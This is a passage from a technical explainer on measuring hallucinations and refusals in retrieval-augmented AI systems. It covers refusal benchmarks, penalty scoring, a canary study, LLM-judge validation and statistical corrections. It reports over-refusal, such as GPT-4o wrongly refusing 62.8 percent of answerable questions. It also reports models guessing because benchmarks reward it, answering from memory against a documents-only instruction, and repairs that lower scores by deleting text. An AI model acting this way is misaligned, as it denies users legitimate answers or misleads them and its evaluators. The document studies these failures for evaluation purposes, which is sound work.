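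Four language models wrote the altered versions, following a catalogue of 176 instructions. A version entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. The single-document set has 1,600 cases based on 100 questions from Natural Questions. The multi-document set has 1,506 cases based on 100 questions in areas such as health, law and finance, each with ten passages, at least half of them distractors. An expert reviewed 180 cases from each set and passed 93.1 percent of the single-document cases and 88.3 percent of the multi-document cases.

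Muhamed and colleagues prompted models to answer only from the passages or else reply with a code for the problem. This separates noticing that an answer is impossible from explaining why. They counted a refusal as correct only if the code matched the flaw. By this standard, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with one document, at 73.0 percent. With several documents, it fell to 36.1 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best result, at 47.4 percent.

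On the single-document set, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 percent of necessary refusals but wrongly refused 62.8 percent of answerable questions. OpenAI's o4-mini missed 21.5 percent of necessary refusals and wrongly refused 17.8 percent of answerable questions. The Claude models missed about 11 percent and wrongly refused 32 to 42 percent. Across models, the two error rates were correlated at −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind usually made more of the other.

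GPT-4o's false refusal rate would probably be much lower on ordinary questions. The benchmark's answerable cases are the low-intensity ones, which deliberately contain a subtle flaw, and the leading models had answered all the original single-document questions correctly. Some of the low-intensity flaws may also be worse than intended, which would make a refusal reasonable.

The 47.4 percent is the share of flawed questions that the best model declined for the right reason, not the share it declined for any reason. GPT-4o declined 92.6 percent of all the multi-document questions, but its refusal accuracy was only 39.9 percent because many of its refusal codes were wrong. On the single-document set, it gave the right code for 54.1 percent of its justified refusals. Models tended to use "missing information" as a catch-all. GPT-4o was right in 98.2 percent of the cases where information was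 missing, but in less than 52 percent of the cases for each of the other flaws.

Some of these mismatches are debatable. If the passages give two salaries out of fifty, "missing information" is a fair explanation for why the average can't be calculated, but the benchmark's correct answer is the code for the wrong level of detail. No model got more than 31.1 percent of those cases right. The missed refusal rate is a better guide for someone who only wants to know whether a system refuses when it should. With several documents, that rate reached 53.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Premier. The reason for a refusal matters more when it determines what the system should do next, such as correcting a false premise or asking which bat the user means.

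Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had more effect. At every size, OLMo 2 models trained on preferences between answers refused correctly more often than those trained only on example answers. At 7 billion parameters, their refusal accuracy was 3.4 times as high.

### Newer models

HopRefusalBench includes models from 2026, and its results differ from those of *RefusalBench*. The best model correctly refused only 42.9 percent of the questions when it could search. But when models did decline, Xie and colleagues found that 84.7 to 98.4 percent of their responses identified the real flaw. GLM-5.1, at the top of that range, declined only 125 of the 889 questions and gave the right reason for 123 of them.

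The prompts may explain much of this. Muhamed and colleagues gave models a list of refusal codes, which encourages them to decline, so the hard part is choosing the right code. Xie and colleagues did not tell models to decline, and they accepted explanations in ordinary language. The models they tested failed mostly by not declining at all. GPT-5.4 correctly refused 28.5 percent of the questions without search and 25.2 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 39.6 and 26.8 percent.

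When a retrieved document contained enough evidence of the flaw for the models to decline, they still searched further and then gave an unsound answer in 15.8 to 42.4 percent of cases. These tests ran with the models' explicit thinking modes off, so the figures may not apply when those modes are on.

### Charging for wrong answers

Error rates describe behaviour, but a buyer comparing several systems may want one score that takes account of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Penalty scoring gives +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal:

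score = (right answers − k × wrong answers) / all questions

The penalty k determines how confident a system should be before it answers. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p)

A refusal scores 0, so answering pays only when p − k(1 − p) is greater than 0, which means

p > k / (k + 1)

The threshold is 50 percent with k = 1, 80 percent with k = 4 and 90 percent with k = 9. Ordinary accuracy is the case k = 0, where a guess can never lower the score.

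Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule but start from the threshold. They set the penalty at t/(1 − t), so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence t. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.) They note that some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers this way. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise for such benchmarks encourage guessing, and that retrieval does not remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

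Kalai and colleagues also want the prompt to state the threshold, so the model can adjust to it. An evaluator could then run the same questions at several thresholds. At a threshold of 90 percent, a model that follows the instruction well should get at least 90 percent of its answers right. Leaving the threshold out measures the product's default behaviour instead, which is what most customers will get.

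A stated threshold helps only if the model's confidence is realistic. In a further test by Muhamed and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet's confidence matched its accuracy best, but when it chose the top confidence level, 90 to 100 percent, its responses were right only 68.5 percent of the time. Those responses include refusals with the wrong code, so the figure does not directly measure the accuracy of its answers. Still, a model this overconfident would answer many questions that an 80 percent threshold should make it decline.

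### True answers to unanswerable questions

In the example with 150 questions, nine answers are true even though the documents do not contain them. Penalty scoring needs a rule for these. With k = 4, a strict rule treats every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong, and a lenient rule gives credit for the true ones:

strict score = (82 − 4 × 23) / 150 = −0.07

lenient score = (91 − 4 × 14) / 150 = +0.23

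A system that refuses everything scores 0, so this one is worse than silence under the strict rule and better under the lenient one.

The case for strict scoring is that a system meant to answer only from its documents has broken that rule in all 15 answers. Users have no document to check these answers against, so they can't tell the nine true ones from the six false ones. Answering from memory does little harm in a test on public facts, but with a private collection, where memory is less likely to supply true answers, it could produce mostly false ones.

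Leniency is easier to defend for a general assistant, whose users care more about whether an answer is true than where it came from. The strict rule penalizes a true answer as much as a false one. It also heavily penalizes the system for the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator fails to find an answer that is in a document, a correct and well-supported response scores −4 instead of +1.

The strict rule is better for a documents-only system, provided that someone has carefully checked the unanswerable questions. An evaluator can make it less strict by scoring true but unsupported answers as 0, which raises the score to +0.17. Publishing the counts 9 and 6 lets readers apply their own rule.

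Even under the lenient rule, this system should decline more often. Only 60 percent of its answers to the unanswerable questions were true, below the 80 percent needed to break even. If it had refused all 15, it would have scored +0.33 under either rule.

Like F1, the penalty score depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 10 unanswerable questions instead of 50 and the system behaved the same way, the strict score would rise from −0.07 to +0.35.

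### The knowledge-gap canary study

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (August 2026) applies strict penalty scoring to commercial products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. The three products ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from the public set SimpleQA-Verified, collected one web page for each, and gave every product the same 1,000 pages. For 18 of the questions, the page turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers call these questions canaries, because answering one is a sign that the system is not keeping to its documents.

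Each product answered every question three times, which gives 54 attempts at the canaries. Three language models graded the answers without knowing which product had written them:

| Product | Right, out of all responses | Right, when answering | Declined | Canaries answered | True canary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
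| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

The three products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini answered nearly every canary, while the other two declined most of them. Gemini would rank first on plain accuracy, partly because 33 of its 53 canary answers were factually correct. Without documents, GPT-5.4 answered only 28.6 percent of the questions correctly, so retrieval mattered far more for accuracy than the choice of product.

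The counts also give false refusal rates of about 2 percent for OpenAI, 10 percent for CustomGPT.ai and well under 1 percent for Gemini. OpenAI's product declined canaries about as reliably as CustomGPT.ai's but refused far fewer answerable questions. Of CustomGPT.ai's 289 refusals of answerable questions, 258 occurred when retrieval returned no sources, so better retrieval would probably remove many of them without making the model more likely to guess.

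The study reports strict scores. Giving credit for the true canary answers instead changes some of the rankings:

| Penalty | OpenAI, strict | OpenAI, lenient | Gemini, strict | Gemini, lenient | CustomGPT.ai, strict | CustomGPT.ai, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| k = 4 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| k = 9 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

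Under the strict rule, OpenAI leads at every penalty and CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at k = 9. Under the lenient rule, Gemini leads at k = 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at every penalty. The ranking also depends on the number of canaries. At k = 4 under the strict rule, CustomGPT.ai would have tied Gemini if 26 of the 1,000 questions had been canaries instead of 18 and the products had behaved the same way. The share of canaries depended on which web pages happened to lack a fact, so the canary rates are more informative than the combined score.

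The researchers found these gaps by chance while checking the pages and kept them as canaries. This is useful because the gaps resemble those in a real collection, where a relevant page leaves out one detail. But with only 18 questions, the rates are imprecise. The description of the check mentions only the page collected for each question, so another of the 1,000 pages might contain an answer, though this is unlikely for many of the questions. The study treats every canary answer as coming from the model's memory, but some of Gemini's 20 false ones may be guesses or misreadings.

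All three authors are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, whose product declined to answer most often, so they have a commercial interest in a scoring method that rewards declining. They disclose this and have released the answers and the judges' votes so that others can recalculate the results. Their product also did not come first on the study's main score.

The products also received different prompts. The researchers told OpenAI's and Gemini's products to rely on the documents and gave them a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform does not accept such a message with each question, so its product never received the instruction to decline, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. They point out that it still declined the most, so the missing instruction is unlikely to have improved its results. But its rates reflect its default behaviour, while the other two products' rates partly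 reflect the prompt.

The comparison between OpenAI and Gemini avoids this problem, because both had the same instruction, and it shows nearly the same gap, with OpenAI answering 22.2 percent of the canaries and Gemini 98.1 percent. This may not hold for Google's other models. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), which tested models without retrieval, Gemini 3 Flash never declined a question, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often as the questions got harder. The canary study used Flash because Google limited the researchers to 250 requests a day for its Pro model. A product built on Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore have declined many more of the canaries.

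## Validating the judge and computing uncertainty

Few evaluators can label thousands of claims by hand, so a judge, usually a language model, labels most of them. The judge's mistakes distort the reported hallucination rate, and adding more questions does not remove this distortion. Evaluators therefore need to compare the judge's labels with people's labels and estimate how far off the rate could be.

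### Telling the judge what to mark

The judge's prompt has to specify whether to check that the documents support an answer or that the answer is true. A true answer that comes from the model's memory and isn't supported by the documents should fail the first check but pass the second. If the prompt uses the word "hallucination" without defining it, the label depends on how the judge interprets the word.

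Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much this choice matters. They had three small open models answer 300 questions from public datasets, which gave 900 answers. Each question came with one or more short reference answers, R. The two criteria for calling an answer hallucinated were:

reference faithfulness: at least one claim in the answer does not follow from R

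factual correctness: at least one claim contradicts R, or is a specific, checkable detail that is false

They disagree when an answer adds something true. If the question is when the Eiffel Tower opened and R is "1889":

| Answer | Hallucinated by faithfulness | Hallucinated by correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | no | no |
| 1889, for the World's Fair | yes | no |
| 1889, in Lyon | yes | yes |
| 1887 | yes | yes |

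One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up details that the reference did not settle. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, and the two agreed on 90.3 percent.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between the two people it was 0.81.

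GPT-5.4's labels for the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B show how it works. With a prompt that asked for faithfulness, the counts were:

| | GPT-5.4 flagged | GPT-5.4 did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Person labelled hallucinated | 133 | 1 |
| Person labelled not hallucinated | 110 | 56 |

The labels agree on 189 of the 300 answers, or 63 percent. But GPT-5.4 flagged 81 percent of the answers and the person flagged 44.7 percent, so by chance they would agree on 46.7 percent (0.81 × 0.447 + 0.19 × 0.553). Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467), or 0.31.

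When the prompt asked for factual correctness instead, false alarms fell from 110 to 20, missed hallucinations rose from 1 to 13, and kappa rose to 0.78. The table compares some of the methods on each model's answers:

| Labelling method | Llama answers | Gemma answers | Mistral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness prompt | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
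| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness prompt | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, correctness prompt | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Strict entailment | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

All of the seven judges except Llama-3-8B, the weakest, agreed better with people on all three sets of answers when the prompt asked for correctness. The threshold for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, was cross-validated by choosing it on two thirds of the answers and testing it on the rest. The strict entailment model, which flagged any answer that did not follow from the reference, flagged 288 of the 300 Llama answers.

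The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, so Valjakka and colleagues tested short and structured versions of both with GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.71 and 0.74 for the two correctness prompts and 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness prompts, so the criterion affected agreement more than the prompt's length and structure did.

This does not show that support-based labels are wrong for RAG, because the human labels targeted truth. When a judge correctly flagged a true but unsupported detail, it was counted as a false alarm. GPT-5.4 may have scored badly because it followed the faithfulness prompt closely. Claude Opus 4.7 scored well with the same prompt, perhaps because it accepted true but unsupported additions, which would be a fault in a judge of support. Valjakka and colleagues accept that support may be the right target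 for RAG. Retrieved passages also contain much more information than a short reference answer, so truth and support should disagree less often in RAG.

To validate a judge for RAG, people should label a sample using the same criterion and the same passages as the judge. The sample should consist of real answers, because easy examples are a weak test. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, passed a check with six simple cases. The sample should also include long answers, because the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, compared with 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens.

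### Human labels that miss errors

A judge can also look worse than it is when the human annotators missed errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues relabelled 2,675 answers from the *RAGTruth* test set for *RT4CHART* (March 2026). A language model flagged the 1,546 answers where its verdict differed from the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original annotators had, and 3.1 times as many hallucinated passages.

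In one example, the source reports that an illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total. The answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators did not mark this as an error. Other additions are more debatable, such as an answer that calls a country a "common route" into Syria when the source calls it the easiest place to enter from.

Roughly 1,750 answers counted as clean under the old labels, and 676 of them now have at least one hallucination label. If scored on the old labels, a detector that matched the new ones perfectly would therefore appear to raise false alarms on about 39 percent of the originally clean answers. A detector that missed the same subtle errors as the original annotators would score better, so low precision on the old labels is weak evidence against a detector.

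High recall on the old labels is also less reassuring, because those labels missed errors. HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, caught 60.8 percent of the hallucinated answers under the new labels. It caught only 26.9 percent in a separate set of 408 answers, where relabelling raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

The new labels have their own biases. The researchers reviewed only the answers where the model disagreed with the original labels, so errors shared by the model and the original labels remain. A check of 70 unreviewed answers found more than 98 percent correctly labelled, which suggests that few such errors remain. The researchers were also developing a detector based on language models, which ranked first on the new labels. Evaluators should rerun a comparison on both sets of labels to see whether the ranking changes.

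### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Once people have labelled a sample of claims, the evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of supported claims it does not flag. These are more useful than kappa for correcting the measured rate of unsupported claims, because kappa also depends on how common such claims are. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the claims were unsupported, but 0.55 if only 5 percent were.

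The share of claims that the judge flags combines real errors with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12 percent of 1,000 claims, the corrected estimate of the unsupported share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3 percent. At that rate, the judge catches about 75 of the 93 unsupported claims and wrongly flags about 45 of the 907 supported ones, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of its flags are wrong, even with a specificity of 95 percent.

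The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes their uncertainty. A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated studies. If the two figures came from 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims, and the claims are independent, the interval for the 9.3 percent estimate runs from about 2 to 15 percent. Treating sensitivity and specificity as exact would wrongly narrow it to about 7 to 12 percent.

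Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because nearly all claims are supported and a small change in the false alarm rate affects many of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the human labels unequally. In this example, their rule assigns about 157 labels to supported claims and 43 to unsupported ones, which narrows the interval from about 13 points to 11.

### When the correction fails

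The correction requires a judge that is clearly better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags supported and unsupported claims at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rules out this case. If the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the estimates cause large changes in the result.

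The correction can also give an impossible answer. If the judge in the example flagged only 4 percent of the claims, the corrected rate would be −1.3 percent, because a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would be expected to flag about 5 percent of claims even if none contained errors. Setting the result to zero hides the problem, which may be that the flagged rate is low by chance or that the specificity doesn't apply to these claims.

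Comparing systems is riskier, since a judge may be more accurate on one system's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an extreme case. Gemma 3's true accuracy on biology exam questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models increased that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3. Correcting each model separately removed the false result but gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

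On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no statistically clear difference in how well the judge graded the two models. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. Evaluators should therefore label a separate sample for each system, especially when their scores are close.

The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. If annotators miss real errors, the judge's correct flags on those errors count as false alarms. Its estimated specificity is then too low, and so is the corrected rate. Calibrating a good judge on the original *RAGTruth* labels would have this effect.

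Sometimes it is better to use the human labels directly. If people label 200 randomly chosen claims and find 19 unsupported, the rate is 9.5 percent, with an interval of 6 to 14 percent. This is narrower than either corrected interval above, which required a judge as well as the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges would have reduced the uncertainty compared with human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini would have done so on an easier task.

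A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

adjusted rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for all claims − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flagged 13 percent of the 200 sampled claims but 12 percent of all the claims. The sample probably had a slightly higher error rate than the full set. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Here it would be about 0.6, which adjusts the human rate of 9.5 percent to 9.5 + 0.6 × (12 − 13), or 8.9 percent. With a weak judge, λ falls toward zero and the human rate barely changes. In the biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

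Lee and colleagues point out that the adjustment can be biased if the sample's true rate differs from the full set's. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For a RAG evaluation, a random sample of each system's own claims is safest because it suits both methods.

### Repeated questions

Asking the same question several times provides less information than asking several different questions. For example, the canary study asked CustomGPT.ai's product each of 18 unanswerable questions three times, and the product answered in 9 of the 54 attempts.

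The Wilson interval is a standard choice for a proportion p from n independent trials, and it works reasonably well with small samples:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. The result depends on how much the three attempts at each question have in common:

| Assumption | Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 9 of 54 | 9 to 29% |
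| Attempts at the same question always agree | 3 of 18 | 6 to 39% |

The rate is 16.7 percent in both rows, but the second interval is much wider. The correct width is probably somewhere between the two, because a model often repeats itself across attempts, but not always. If the correlation between attempts were 0.5, the 54 attempts would provide about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would be 7 to 35 percent.

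Resampling by question, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to guess the correlation:

1. Draw 18 questions at random from the 18, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all three attempts for each question drawn.
3. Calculate the rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the rates.

The same approach works for claims. Ten claims from one answer share a question and a set of passages, so the evaluator should keep them together when resampling. Valjakka and colleagues similarly kept the three models' answers to each question together when they calculated the interval for agreement between their two annotators. If the rate is corrected for the judge's errors, the evaluator should also resample the human-labelled data each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

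Resampling works poorly with very few questions. If a product had declined all 18 canaries in every attempt, every resample would give a rate of zero, wrongly suggesting that the true rate is certain to be zero. The Wilson interval for 0 of 18 runs from 0 to 18 percent.

Repeated attempts still show how consistently a system answers. But even a thousand attempts would give a precise rate only for those 18 questions, not for the questions future users will ask. NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Its report AI 800-3 estimates accuracy on the wider set with statistical models that account for each question's difficulty. NIST tested these statistical models on results from 22 language models and found that they measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

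### Comparing two systems

When two systems answer the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Suppose system A hallucinates on 30 of 200 questions and system B on 20:

| | B hallucinates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucinates | 15 | 15 |
| A does not | 5 | 165 |

If the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, the interval for the 5-point difference is about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Pairing the answers by question narrows the interval to about 0.7 to 9.3 points, because the systems often fail on the same hard questions, and those shared failures don't indicate which system is better.

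McNemar's test uses only the 20 questions where the systems differ. If the systems were equally good, each should do better on about half of these, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. The test assumes one result per question, so with repeated attempts, resampling the questions and recalculating the difference each time is better.

An evaluator who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Choosing the main comparisons in advance and correcting for multiple tests, for example with Holm's method, helps reduce this problem.

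### Lowering the rate by deleting text

A system can lower its hallucination rate by writing less. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) tested three ways of repairing 916 *RAGTruth* answers that a detector had flagged. A language model scored how well the source supported each claim. The system then deleted low-scoring claims, replaced them with source text, or rewrote them. If a replacement or rewrite failed the checks, the system could still delete the claim.

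Three judges then labelled the original and repaired answers. The last three columns give the fall, in percentage points, in the share of answers each judge labelled hallucinated:

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64.3% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 74.8% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

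All three judges ranked deletion first, although it removed over a third of the text, including some that the source supported. For example, deletion removed the whole claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", although the source supported the prison term and only the date was unsupported. Among the claims marked for repair that the researchers could match to the original human labels, only 40 percent overlapped a labelled hallucination. The true share of hallucinations may be higher because those labels are incomplete.

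The ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the reductions. The Qwen judge flagged 74.4 percent of the answers that people had labelled clean, and the Gemma judge flagged 97.7 percent. Based on the published counts, Gemma's sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1.02, so correcting its rates would mean dividing by about 0.02, which would greatly magnify any error in them.

An evaluation therefore needs to report both the hallucination rate and coverage, the share of the reference answer's claims that the response contains. Deleting the three unsupported claims from the ten-claim answer about the Eiffel Tower would lower the unsupported rate from 30 percent to zero. But one of the three correctly said that the tower was built for the World's Fair, so coverage would fall from four of the six reference claims to three.

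The amount of text kept is a poor measure of coverage. In one repair, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its menu. The replacement counted as text kept, although the information about the ambiance was gone. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete or helpful, so their results do not show which repair is best for readers.

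### Reporting checklist

Official guidance on these methods is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also covers automated evaluations, including those graded by a language model. The items on judges and intervals below largely follow Fiedler, who gives more specific advice for reporting judge results.

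- **Target:** State whether the rate measures support or truth, the text that the judge compared answers with, and the denominator.
- **Data:** Give the versions of the knowledge base, system and judge, and publish the judge's prompt.
- **Human labels:** Report how many claims or answers people labelled for each system, how they chose them, and how often two people agreed.
- **Judge:** Give its sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals.
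- **Correction:** Publish the raw rate beside the corrected one, and name the method. If the judge is barely better than chance, rely on the human labels.
- **Uncertainty:** Report the number of distinct questions as well as the number of attempts. Resample by question, and state whether the interval includes uncertainty about the judge.
- **Comparisons:** Compare systems on the same questions, in pairs, and report the interval for the difference.
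- **Coverage and refusals:** Report coverage, false refusals and missed refusals beside the hallucination rate.
- **Sources of error:** Give separate counts for grounded errors, parametric errors, misreadings and errors of undetermined origin.
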